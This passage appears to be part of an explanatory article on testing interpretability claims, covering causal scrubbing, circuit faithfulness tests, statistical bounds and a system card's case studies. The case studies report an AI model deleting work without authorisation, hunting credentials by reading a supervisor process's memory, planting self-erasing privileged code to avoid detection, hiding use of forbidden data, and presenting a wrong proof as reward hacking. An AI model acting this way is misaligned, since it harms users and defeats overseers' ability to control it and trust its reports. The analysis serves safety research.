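The theorem also covers absurd algorithms. Suppose a model either cheats or stays honest on each prompt. A proposed algorithm stores whether the prompt has an even number of words, then counts the words again. If the stored value matches the second count, the algorithm does what the model does. Otherwise, it does the opposite. The stored value is always correct in normal runs, so the algorithm agrees with the model. Under the five assumptions, a researcher can use some map to reverse the network's behaviour whenever they change the stored value. A perfect score would then seem to show that whether the word count is even controls whether the model cheats.

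The theorem guarantees that *some* map matches the network to the algorithm, so a failed map can't refute that claim, and the researcher can keep searching for one that succeeds. Successful maps also exist for every rival algorithm, so finding one isn't evidence for this algorithm.

A test can refute a claim about one particular map. A researcher might publish a map φ and then test it on twenty new swaps, each with two equally likely outcomes. If φ had captured nothing, it would predict all twenty outcomes correctly by chance about once in a million attempts.

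Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a researcher can find such a map, which a proof that one exists doesn't show. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and maps made of small invertible neural networks. On the indirect-object task, the maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because such models violate its fifth assumption.

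The search for a map did not always succeed. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal, and tried to match it to an algorithm that merely copies the first vector. Accuracy stayed near 50%. With only 1,000 training examples, the map fitted them almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million its accuracy did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it was probably too complex for the neural network they used to represent it.

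### Many explanations for one small network

A restricted search can still find more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

They first listed every circuit in the network and kept the 85 that computed XOR on their own. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the recorded activations. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

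They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, so this causal test did not distinguish between two incompatible accounts of how the network computes XOR. There were 159 ways to assign neurons to variables, not counting assignments that extended another.

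As the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment of neurons to an algorithm.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them all. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. They also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may really compute something twice, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads.

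More realistic data didn't remove the ambiguity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because several may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

A claim that an activation makes cheating more likely can be true even if the model's behaviour has many valid explanations. But someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism has to rule out the other explanations, which requires an input or intervention for which they predict different results.

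### Activations outside the usual range

Both the misleading MLP direction and Sutter and colleagues' proof depend on activations that the network doesn't normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often move activations away from their natural distribution. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the network responds. In the toy model, setting the first number to 50 is unnatural but harmless, but setting the second to 1 changes the output.

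Checking the strength along the patched direction may not reveal that the activation is unnatural. After the misleading patch in the toy model, the strength along v is √2, the same as its natural value on input A, but the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs naturally. A researcher who steers towards "desperate" at a strength seen in ordinary runs could also create an unnatural activation, so the comparison with ordinary runs should include other directions that later layers use.

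Sparse autoencoders add a further complication because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. If a researcher edits a feature and inserts the reconstruction, the output may change because of the edit or because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

h′ = h + D·(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and the columns of D are the features' directions. The part of h that the autoencoder can't reconstruct stays unchanged. They point out that the edited activation may still lie outside the natural distribution, and they recommend replacement values that occur naturally. However, the toy model shows that even a natural value can form an unnatural combination with the rest of the activation.

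*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also proposes a modified training loss for the intervention. On synthetic tasks, this loss could make interventions work better outside the conditions they were trained on. But an activation close to natural ones can still act through a dormant pathway, so a researcher has to check the pathway as well.

### Which checks expose a false claim

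The table shows how four checks apply to the two main examples in this section. "Passes" means that the false claim survives the check.

| Check | MLP direction in GPT-2 small | Non-linear map on an untrained Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps | Passes | Fails |
| Test on new names | Passes | Fails |
| Patch the whole component | Fails | Not tried |
| Compare with random weights | Fails | Fails |

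Linear maps did well on Pythia only once the model had learned the task, which suggests that they depend on what the model has learned. But allowing only linear maps can't exclude the misleading direction in GPT-2, which is linear. It can also miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly. In the network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse on the third layer, whereas non-linear maps were nearly perfect on every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

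The main test used new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training data. When the test used entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model and still worked perfectly on the trained one. As with probes, holding out individual examples isn't enough. A map for cheating should be tested on coding tasks and wordings that weren't used to find it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing probe results with those from random networks. For an intervention, this comparison should randomise only the component being tested. The misleading GPT-2 direction works because trained heads before the MLP write the position signal and trained heads after it read that signal. A fully random GPT-2 would probably have neither kind of head, so the direction might appear to depend on training. Randomising only the MLP showed that its weights were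 irrelevant.

The most direct check is to follow the signal through an ordinary run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list "pathway exclusivity" among the assumptions that interpretability papers usually leave unstated. This is the assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Makelov and colleagues tested this assumption for their residual-stream direction and found that the S-inhibition heads write to that direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

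The "desperate" direction is less exposed to this problem than the MLP direction, because it lies in the residual stream, which all later layers read, and because it came from stories rather than from a search for directions that change cheating. It could still combine a part that rises on impossible tasks with an unrelated part that affects cheating when a researcher adds the direction. To check, a researcher could find which components write to the direction when tests fail and which later components read it, then block that route in an unsteered run. If the model still cheated at the same rate, and no other components had compensated for the block, the steering result would not explain why the model ordinarily cheats.

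## Searching for counterexamples and bounding how common they are

A full hypothesis about why a model cheats specifies which activations matter, what each represents, and which make no difference. Researchers can test all of this at once by making every change that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, turns this idea into an algorithm. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The algorithm then replaces each part's activation with one from another input, chosen at random from the inputs on which that step gives the same result. For parts that the diagram leaves out, the replacement can come from any input. The algorithm makes all the swaps in the same run. If the hypothesis is true, the model's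 average performance should not change.

In the post's example, a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the results, and the third number is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the algorithm can swap A's activations between these inputs, but not B's, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.

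Suppose the hypothesis wrongly puts A's threshold at 5, and the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9. The algorithm then treats a 2 and a 5 as interchangeable, although the model doesn't. This can cause errors only in the 24% of inputs where the first digit is at most 5 and the second is at most 3. The right answer is yes for a third of these inputs, because their first digit is 4 or 5. The scrubbed model also answers yes a third of the time, but at random, so it is wrong on 4/9 of these inputs, or 10.7% of all inputs.

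On Redwood's scale, 0% is the model's performance against shuffled labels and 100% is its normal performance. This model would be wrong on 26.9% of inputs if the labels were shuffled. Measured by error rate, the false hypothesis therefore scores 1 − 10.7/26.9, or about 60%.

The researchers tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Parts of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the whole scored 72%. Their first hypothesis about how a two-layer model continues repeated text scored 35%, and a revised version that let information flow along more paths scored 86%. One of them later admitted, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In the threshold example, a score of 60% could come from a slightly wrong threshold or from a missing part. The team stopped doing interpretability research a few months later, partly because of these results.

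For a trigger claim, the hypothesis might be that only the "desperate" strength just before the response affects whether the model cheats. The algorithm would swap everything else in the activation freely between prompts, but swap the strength only between prompts where it is equal. Since two readings are almost never equal, the researcher would first have to sort them into bands. Wider bands make the hypothesis stronger, because they allow more swaps.

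### False hypotheses that pass

A false hypothesis can score 100% if errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit, causal scrubbing may replace the first bit at random. This changes the model's answer on half of the inputs but leaves its accuracy unchanged.

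A second model in the post adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is randomly −1 or 1, and always gives a total that is 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Swapping that number reduces the error to 0 in a quarter of cases, raises it to 4 in another quarter and leaves it at 2 in the rest, so the average error is still 2.

Both failures disappear if the researcher compares the scrubbed model's output with the original output on each input, instead of comparing two averages. A commenter on the post objects that this would penalise a hypothesis for not explaining random noise in the model, which may not matter for its performance. That objection is reasonable when the aim is to explain average performance, but a trigger claim is about which runs produce the output, so the comparison should be made input by input.

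Causal scrubbing also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the dataset. If every impossible task also has a tight deadline, a hypothesis about impossibility and one about deadlines allow the same swaps. Nor can it tell two sorting methods apart if the diagram has a single step called "sort". A hypothesis may also score too well if it leaves out components that suppress an output, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

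One of the Redwood researchers later suggested replacing the random swaps with the permitted swaps that do the most damage. This would catch errors that cancel each other out, since a single bad swap can expose them. However, the worst result gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is overall.

### The inputs on which a circuit does worst

Researchers can also search over inputs for counterexamples. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits: the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit and the docstring circuit. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

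They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from altered prompts, then measured how much the circuit's next-token prediction differed from the full model's. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions are the same. The table covers a million pairs of original and altered prompts per circuit.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
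| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the full model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%. At 8.83, the probability is about one in 7,000. The indirect-object circuit's worst case is more than 15 standard deviations from its mean, so readers can't infer the worst case from the mean.

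The sentences on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after an outing with Stephen. The full model completes the sentence with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob". Eight of the ten worst sentences in one list involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the dataset contains only eight objects, so the explanation still needs to be tested on new objects. But objects play no part in the published three-step rule, so any strong effect of the object is evidence that the rule is incomplete.

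When the altered prompts could also differ in object and place, the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. The circuit therefore depends on context from the rest of the model even in typical cases. The greater-than circuit held up best, and its most likely answer was a permissible year even on its ten worst inputs.

### Pass marks that depend on the test

A large divergence shows that a circuit is incomplete, but not whether it is still a good approximation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

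- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no connection whose removal makes as little difference as removing a randomly added one.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small networks passed all three tests. Of the circuits found in trained models, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss.

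A circuit can fall short of these demanding ideals and still have value. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they assume that the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against it. With only five inputs, a circuit that did worse than the model on every one would still pass the equivalence test. A model that did better than the circuit 60% of the time would be within the permitted tolerance, and it would win all five comparisons with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is above the 5% cutoff. The researchers didn't measure how often bad circuits pass.

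A circuit's faithfulness score can change with the details of the ablation. The original researchers reported that the indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the ablation method and got a wide range of scores. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%, while ablating at every token position lowered it.

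Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 500%)/2, or about 288%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and they concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

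They also argue that the ablation partly defines the task. In one small programmed network, a connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Neither result is wrong, but a researcher who chooses the ablation after seeing both scores can make the same hypothesis pass or fail.

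The choice of data adds more variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated automatic circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33.

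Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Exact patching effects on the indirect-object task varied widely between prompts, and fast approximations added further error. Because a cutoff determined which connections were included, small differences in their scores could change the circuit. Some of this variation may be real, because a component can matter on one prompt and not on another. Either way, a single run can't show which connections belong to a stable circuit, and the researchers recommend reporting how much the result changes under resampling.

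### What a clean record shows

A search for bad cases can prove that counterexamples exist, but it can't show how common they are. For that, the researcher needs random trials. If counterexamples occur at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n independent trials produce no counterexamples, the upper bound on the counterexample rate p is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This comes from setting the probability of seeing no counterexamples, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p. After 300 trials without a counterexample, the rate could still be 1%, or about 10,000 counterexamples in a million runs. With one counterexample in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

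Only trials that could have produced a counterexample count towards the sample size. To test whether a high "desperate" reading always leads to cheating, a researcher needs runs with a high reading. If the reading rises in only 30 of 300 rollouts and the model cheats in all 30, the upper bound on the exception rate is about 10%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose some tasks always produce counterexamples and others never do. Then 300 clean rollouts from six randomly chosen tasks count as only six trials, and up to 39% of tasks could still be ones that always produce counterexamples.

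The same reasoning works for graded scores. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 59 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 95th percentile of a circuit's divergence. With 95% confidence, the largest of the 59 is at least as high as the true percentile, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Every such bound applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled. Finding no counterexamples in short coding puzzles doesn't bound how common they are in long agent sessions, and testing only sentences about drinks and computers wouldn't have revealed the trouble with necklaces. Sampling real transcripts, edited where the test requires it, would bring the trials closer to ordinary use.

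### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the first 300 trials as they come in doesn't affect the bound, because it doesn't change whether they contain a counterexample. But the bound becomes meaningless if the analyst blames each counterexample on the set-up, starts again, and reports only a batch that has none. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of containing no counterexamples, so an analyst who runs up to 14 batches has an even chance of getting at least one such batch.

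Averages have a similar problem even if the analyst keeps all the data. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst runs it after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers intervals that allow for repeated checking. The researcher first states a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the model and its explanation disagree. Let θ be the average score over those distributions and Cₙ the interval after n trials. The guarantee is

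P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the analyst can stop at any point, for any reason, and the interval at that point will contain θ with at least 95% probability.

The simplest version gives each n a share of the permitted error, δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed average. After 300 trials this distance is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the corresponding interval with n fixed in advance.

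A sharper version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average isn't m. With Yₜ as the score on trial t and λₜ as the stake, the capital after n trials is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) · … · (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

The gambler chooses each stake before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the capital reaches 20. Asiaee caps the stake at 1/2, so after n clean trials the capital against a failure rate of m is at most (1 + m/2)ⁿ. This gives a bound of roughly 6/n, or 2% after 300 trials. Being able to check the results at any time therefore requires about twice as many trials as the 3/n rule for the same bound.

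The method also lets the analyst concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A fixed share of the draws still comes from the stated distribution, and each result counts for less the more the search favoured that intervention, so the result for an intervention made four times as likely gets a quarter of the weight. The analyst may use earlier results to plan the next draw, but has to fix the plan before seeing the new score. The inputs must still be independent draws from the stated distribution. Searching for prompts that are likely to produce failures would require weighting the prompts in the same way.

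In 500 simulated runs per setting, including some with a check after every ten trials, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. Asiaee then tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, by swapping internal values between images. A version that kept 256 of 512 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 trials to certify agreement of at least 90%, and the simpler interval needed 1,141. Agreement fell to 68.9% when the chance of a swap was 50%, so each figure applies only to the swap rate at which it was measured.

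On the indirect-object task, restoring 13 heads of GPT-2 small recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and 357 trials were enough to certify at least 95%. Restoring only three name-mover heads recovered 96.4% and also passed certification, after 840 trials. As with other denoising results, certifying these late heads doesn't show where the answer originates.

Directed search didn't save trials in these experiments. To show that a poor explanation agreed with the network less than 70% of the time, random sampling took a median of 88 trials, and the two directed methods took 118 and 201. The comparison used only five runs per method. The failures were also common, and directed search might do better when they are rare.

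A researcher who tests many hypotheses and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of hypotheses. For 171 emotion directions, this raises the fixed-n bound after 300 clean trials from 1% to 2.7%.

### Proofs that cover every input

Sampling leaves some inputs untested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs. Each model read four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The models had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and the vector at each position had 32 entries. Each had about 8,300 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

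There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run each model on all of them. This brute-force proof gave an average accuracy of 99.92% across 151 trained models and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. The researchers also found that the models solve the task using the head, which attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

This explanation allows shorter proofs because it makes many inputs equivalent, so the proof checks only the worst member of each group. The proof assigns the most damaging possible value to anything the explanation doesn't cover, which is the worst-case counterpart of ablating it.

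| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the head | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its bound is still within five percentage points of the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same effort.

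A proof can cover every input without ruling out every counterexample. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on up to nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them. The models actually failed on about 13,000 inputs on average, a count that only the brute-force check could establish.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is noise that the explanation leaves out. In an ordinary run, small unexplained terms from different components partly cancel. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, unless the researcher can rule that out. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound from one component to the next. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for models that were right more than 99.9% of the time.

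## Case studies in system cards

Gross and colleagues could check every possible input to their small models, but claims about the largest models often rest on a few transcripts. Many of these claims appear in system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains three analyses that link activations to misbehaviour.

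| Analysis | How Anthropic chose the episodes | Tools reported | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Internal coding transcripts that contained a destructive action | Emotion vectors, persona vectors, sparse-autoencoder features | Steering |
| Concealment | Two rare transcripts in which the model covered up what it had done | Sparse-autoencoder features, activation verbalizer | None reported |
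| Task failure | Two transcripts of repeated failure, with no stated selection rule | Emotion vectors | None reported |

Researchers build a persona vector by comparing activations recorded while the model plays different characters. The activation verbalizer is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to take a single activation as input and describe its content in words. Its descriptions can include made-up details, but when a concept recurs across many tokens, Anthropic treats that as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

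### Steering destructive actions

A destructive action here is one that is hard to reverse and that the user did not authorise, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic took real examples from internal coding sessions with an earlier version of the model, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and sampled new continuations. The researchers then steered the model with a large set of vectors and features they expected to matter.

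Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less in its private reasoning and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or with persona vectors such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effects. Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions lead the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones lead it to deliberate first.

Activations in unsteered transcripts followed the same pattern. Activations for pleasant emotions were higher before destructive actions than before harmless responses in similar transcripts, and those for unpleasant emotions and careful personas were lower. This analysis is the strongest of the three because the steered and unsteered results agree.

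However, the harmless responses in this comparison all began with deliberation, so the readings may predict whether the model deliberates rather than whether it is about to destroy something. Readings from harmless actions that the model took without deliberating would help distinguish these explanations. The proposal that emotion affects behaviour through deliberation needs a separate test, such as steering the model while forcing it either to deliberate or to act immediately.

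All of these transcripts had already brought the model close to a destructive action, so the results don't show how often a "peaceful" activation leads to destructive actions in ordinary sessions. Anthropic also doesn't describe a control with random directions. Such a control matters more when researchers try many candidates and highlight those with reliable effects.

### Amplifying a feature for risky code

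In another session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it searched for them and eventually tried to read the live memory of the process that supervised it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory. The recording alone does not establish that the feature drives such searches.

When Anthropic amplified the feature, the search became less common because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. The first result refutes the claim that amplifying the feature makes the search more likely, at least on this transcript and at the strengths tested.

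Anthropic reports that in some other settings, moderately amplifying the feature increased misbehaviour before refusals took over. It infers that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. As support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions. But the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, so the overlap is slight.

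Anthropic chose this transcript because it contained a credential search, so almost any disturbance to the model's activations might have made the search less frequent. Testing random directions would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance in general. A general disturbance is less likely to explain the rise in refusals.

The example also shows a weakness in how Anthropic summarised the steering of destructive actions. Anthropic subtracted the rate under negative steering from the rate under positive steering. If a model searches for credentials in 60% of unsteered continuations and in 20% when researchers steer in either direction, the difference between the two steered rates is zero, although both interventions had a large effect.

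### Features active during a cover-up

The two concealment transcripts came from internal coding sessions with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to insert code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file. It designed the code to erase itself afterwards. Features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up commands, and the verbalizer's output included "cleanup to avoid detection".

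In the other case, the user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model ran an overly broad search that accidentally displayed the answer. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from and widened the confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared.

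That change shows that the cheating features were not active throughout the session, which fits Anthropic's view that the search was an accident. It doesn't show that the features caused the concealment, since seeing a forbidden answer could activate them whether or not the model then disclosed having seen it. The missing comparison is with sessions in which the model saw a forbidden answer and reported it.

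The model also called its workaround "sneaky" and wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so features for concealment may partly reflect these words. The self-erasing code is a better test because the model's comment gave an innocent reason for it, to keep later file comparisons clean. Running the same tools on ordinary clean-up code would show whether the manipulation features distinguish concealment from tidiness.

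### Selecting on both the activation and the behaviour

Anthropic also searched training transcripts automatically, flagging any in which a chosen feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts. It dropped groups in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept, and kept those with notable or concerning behaviour. Researchers reviewed the worst of these by hand.

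This is a sensible way to find problems, but it removes the evidence needed to test a trigger claim. The flag excludes misbehaviour without a strong activation, and the later filters exclude strong activations without misbehaviour, so only cases with both remain. Suppose the flag uses a feature unrelated to misbehaviour and picks out 1% of a million transcripts, and 1% of all transcripts contain misbehaviour. About 100 transcripts will have both, which is more than enough for a set of striking examples.

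Reporting the transcripts that the pipeline dropped would be useful. Counting strong activations with no concerning behaviour would give a first estimate of how often the supposed trigger occurs without the output.

### "Desperate" before reward hacking

The third analysis is in the card's section on model welfare. Anthropic reports that readings for "desperate" and "frustrated" rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task and, in some cases, before reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to measure). It presents two traces and gives no rates.

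In one case study, the model tried to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" reading rose through the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model returned to this approach 56 times, and the reading spiked again when the model briefly expressed doubt that the approach would work. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose near the end, as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

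In the other case, a broken command-line tool returned no output over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early. The "desperate" reading rose gradually, then fluctuated as the model tried stranger workarounds, such as sending data through network address lookups. The model finally apologised for being unable to answer. If a trigger claim covers broken tools and counts only a false answer as the output, this trace is evidence that the activation is not sufficient to trigger that output.

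Both traces also make it hard to tell whether a rise came shortly before or shortly after a decision, because Anthropic averaged the readings over 500 tokens in the first and 2,000 in the second. In the second transcript, the model wrote code comments such as "Desperate hack", so the vector may partly have responded to the model's own words. Anthropic says only that some undesirable behaviour "may be downstream" of negative emotion representations, and these traces don't support a stronger claim.

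### Emotions or situations

Peiris compares her situational account with the view that emotion vectors measure emotion-like internal states that drive behaviour. In her account, the model represents how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and the vectors capture only the part of this that correlates with emotional language.

Peiris argues that the stories used to build the vectors can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it, and that the vectors miss anything at right angles to all 171 of them. Both points are correct. She also cites the card's finding that emotion readings on tasks the models preferred correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but inconsistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). This supports her doubt about the labels, but it doesn't show that the model represents situations instead.

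She then argues that the findings conflict if emotions drive behaviour, because unpleasant emotions reduced destructive actions while "desperate" rose before reward hacking. The findings do conflict if pleasantness alone determines behaviour, but not if different emotions have different effects, or if the same emotion affects hasty deletion differently from cheating after many failures. Steering with "desperate" in the destructive-action test would show whether it makes the model pause, as frustration does.

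Peiris also finds it anomalous that the "satisfied" reading rose while the model presented a wrong proof. But people feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have solved a problem. The rise would be puzzling only if the model represented its proof as wrong at the time.

Her next premise is that Anthropic did not report emotion vectors and sparse-autoencoder features together on the concealment or task-failure episodes. This is accurate, though as Peiris acknowledges, Anthropic may have run the missing analyses without publishing them. She proposes to fill the gap in three ways:

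- Measure emotion vectors during the two cover-ups. If they stay flat while concealment features are strongly active, what matters for safety lies outside the emotion vectors.
- Compute how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for the risky-code feature.
- Measure sparse-autoencoder features during the task failures. If features for reward hacking become active before "desperate" or together with it, she concludes that desperation is a correlate of the situation and not the cause of the hack.

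These measurements are easy and worth making, but they would distinguish the two accounts less clearly than Peiris suggests. Flat emotion readings during a cover-up would refute the claim that emotions drive all misbehaviour, but would leave open whether "desperate" drives cheating on impossible tasks. Active emotion readings would not refute the situational account, because it holds that emotion vectors respond to situations that people describe emotionally.

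The proposed test of timing has a similar gap, because desperation could still be a cause even if a situational feature came first. A representation of having few options might raise the "desperate" activation, which might then make cheating more likely. Testing for mediation on the "desperate" strength, and then on the situational feature, would separate this chain from a mere correlation. Peiris accepts that if the emotion vectors prove inadequate, identifying the right representation would take interventions of some kind.

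### Does composed cheating count against desperation?

Peiris's most direct evidence comes from the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5. The model cheated in composed text when steered towards "desperate" and in agitated text when steered away from "calm". She argues that if desperation were the cause, amplifying it should have made the model's behaviour visibly desperate.

This conclusion follows only if desperation can't affect actions without also affecting tone. But people can act out of desperation while sounding calm, and a model's training may discourage emotional language more strongly than it discourages shortcuts. Desperation could then cause a shortcut without changing the model's tone.

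The objection also doesn't change the result of the intervention, which altered the rate of cheating whatever the tone of the text. Calm text that accompanies cheating is evidence about what the direction represents. Suppose calm text has a probability of 80% if the direction represents a situation and 50% if it represents desperation. Observing calm text then multiplies the odds that the direction represents a situation rather than desperation by 1.6, which is weak evidence.

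Later in her note, Peiris writes that "desperation steering changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome". This reverses what Sofroniew and colleagues found and what she reports earlier. Their result does support one of her practical concerns, since a monitor for emotional language would have missed this cheating.

### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Readings like those in the concealment analysis would be more persuasive if they helped people predict behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such readings do, using CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour and looks for its causes by editing prompts.

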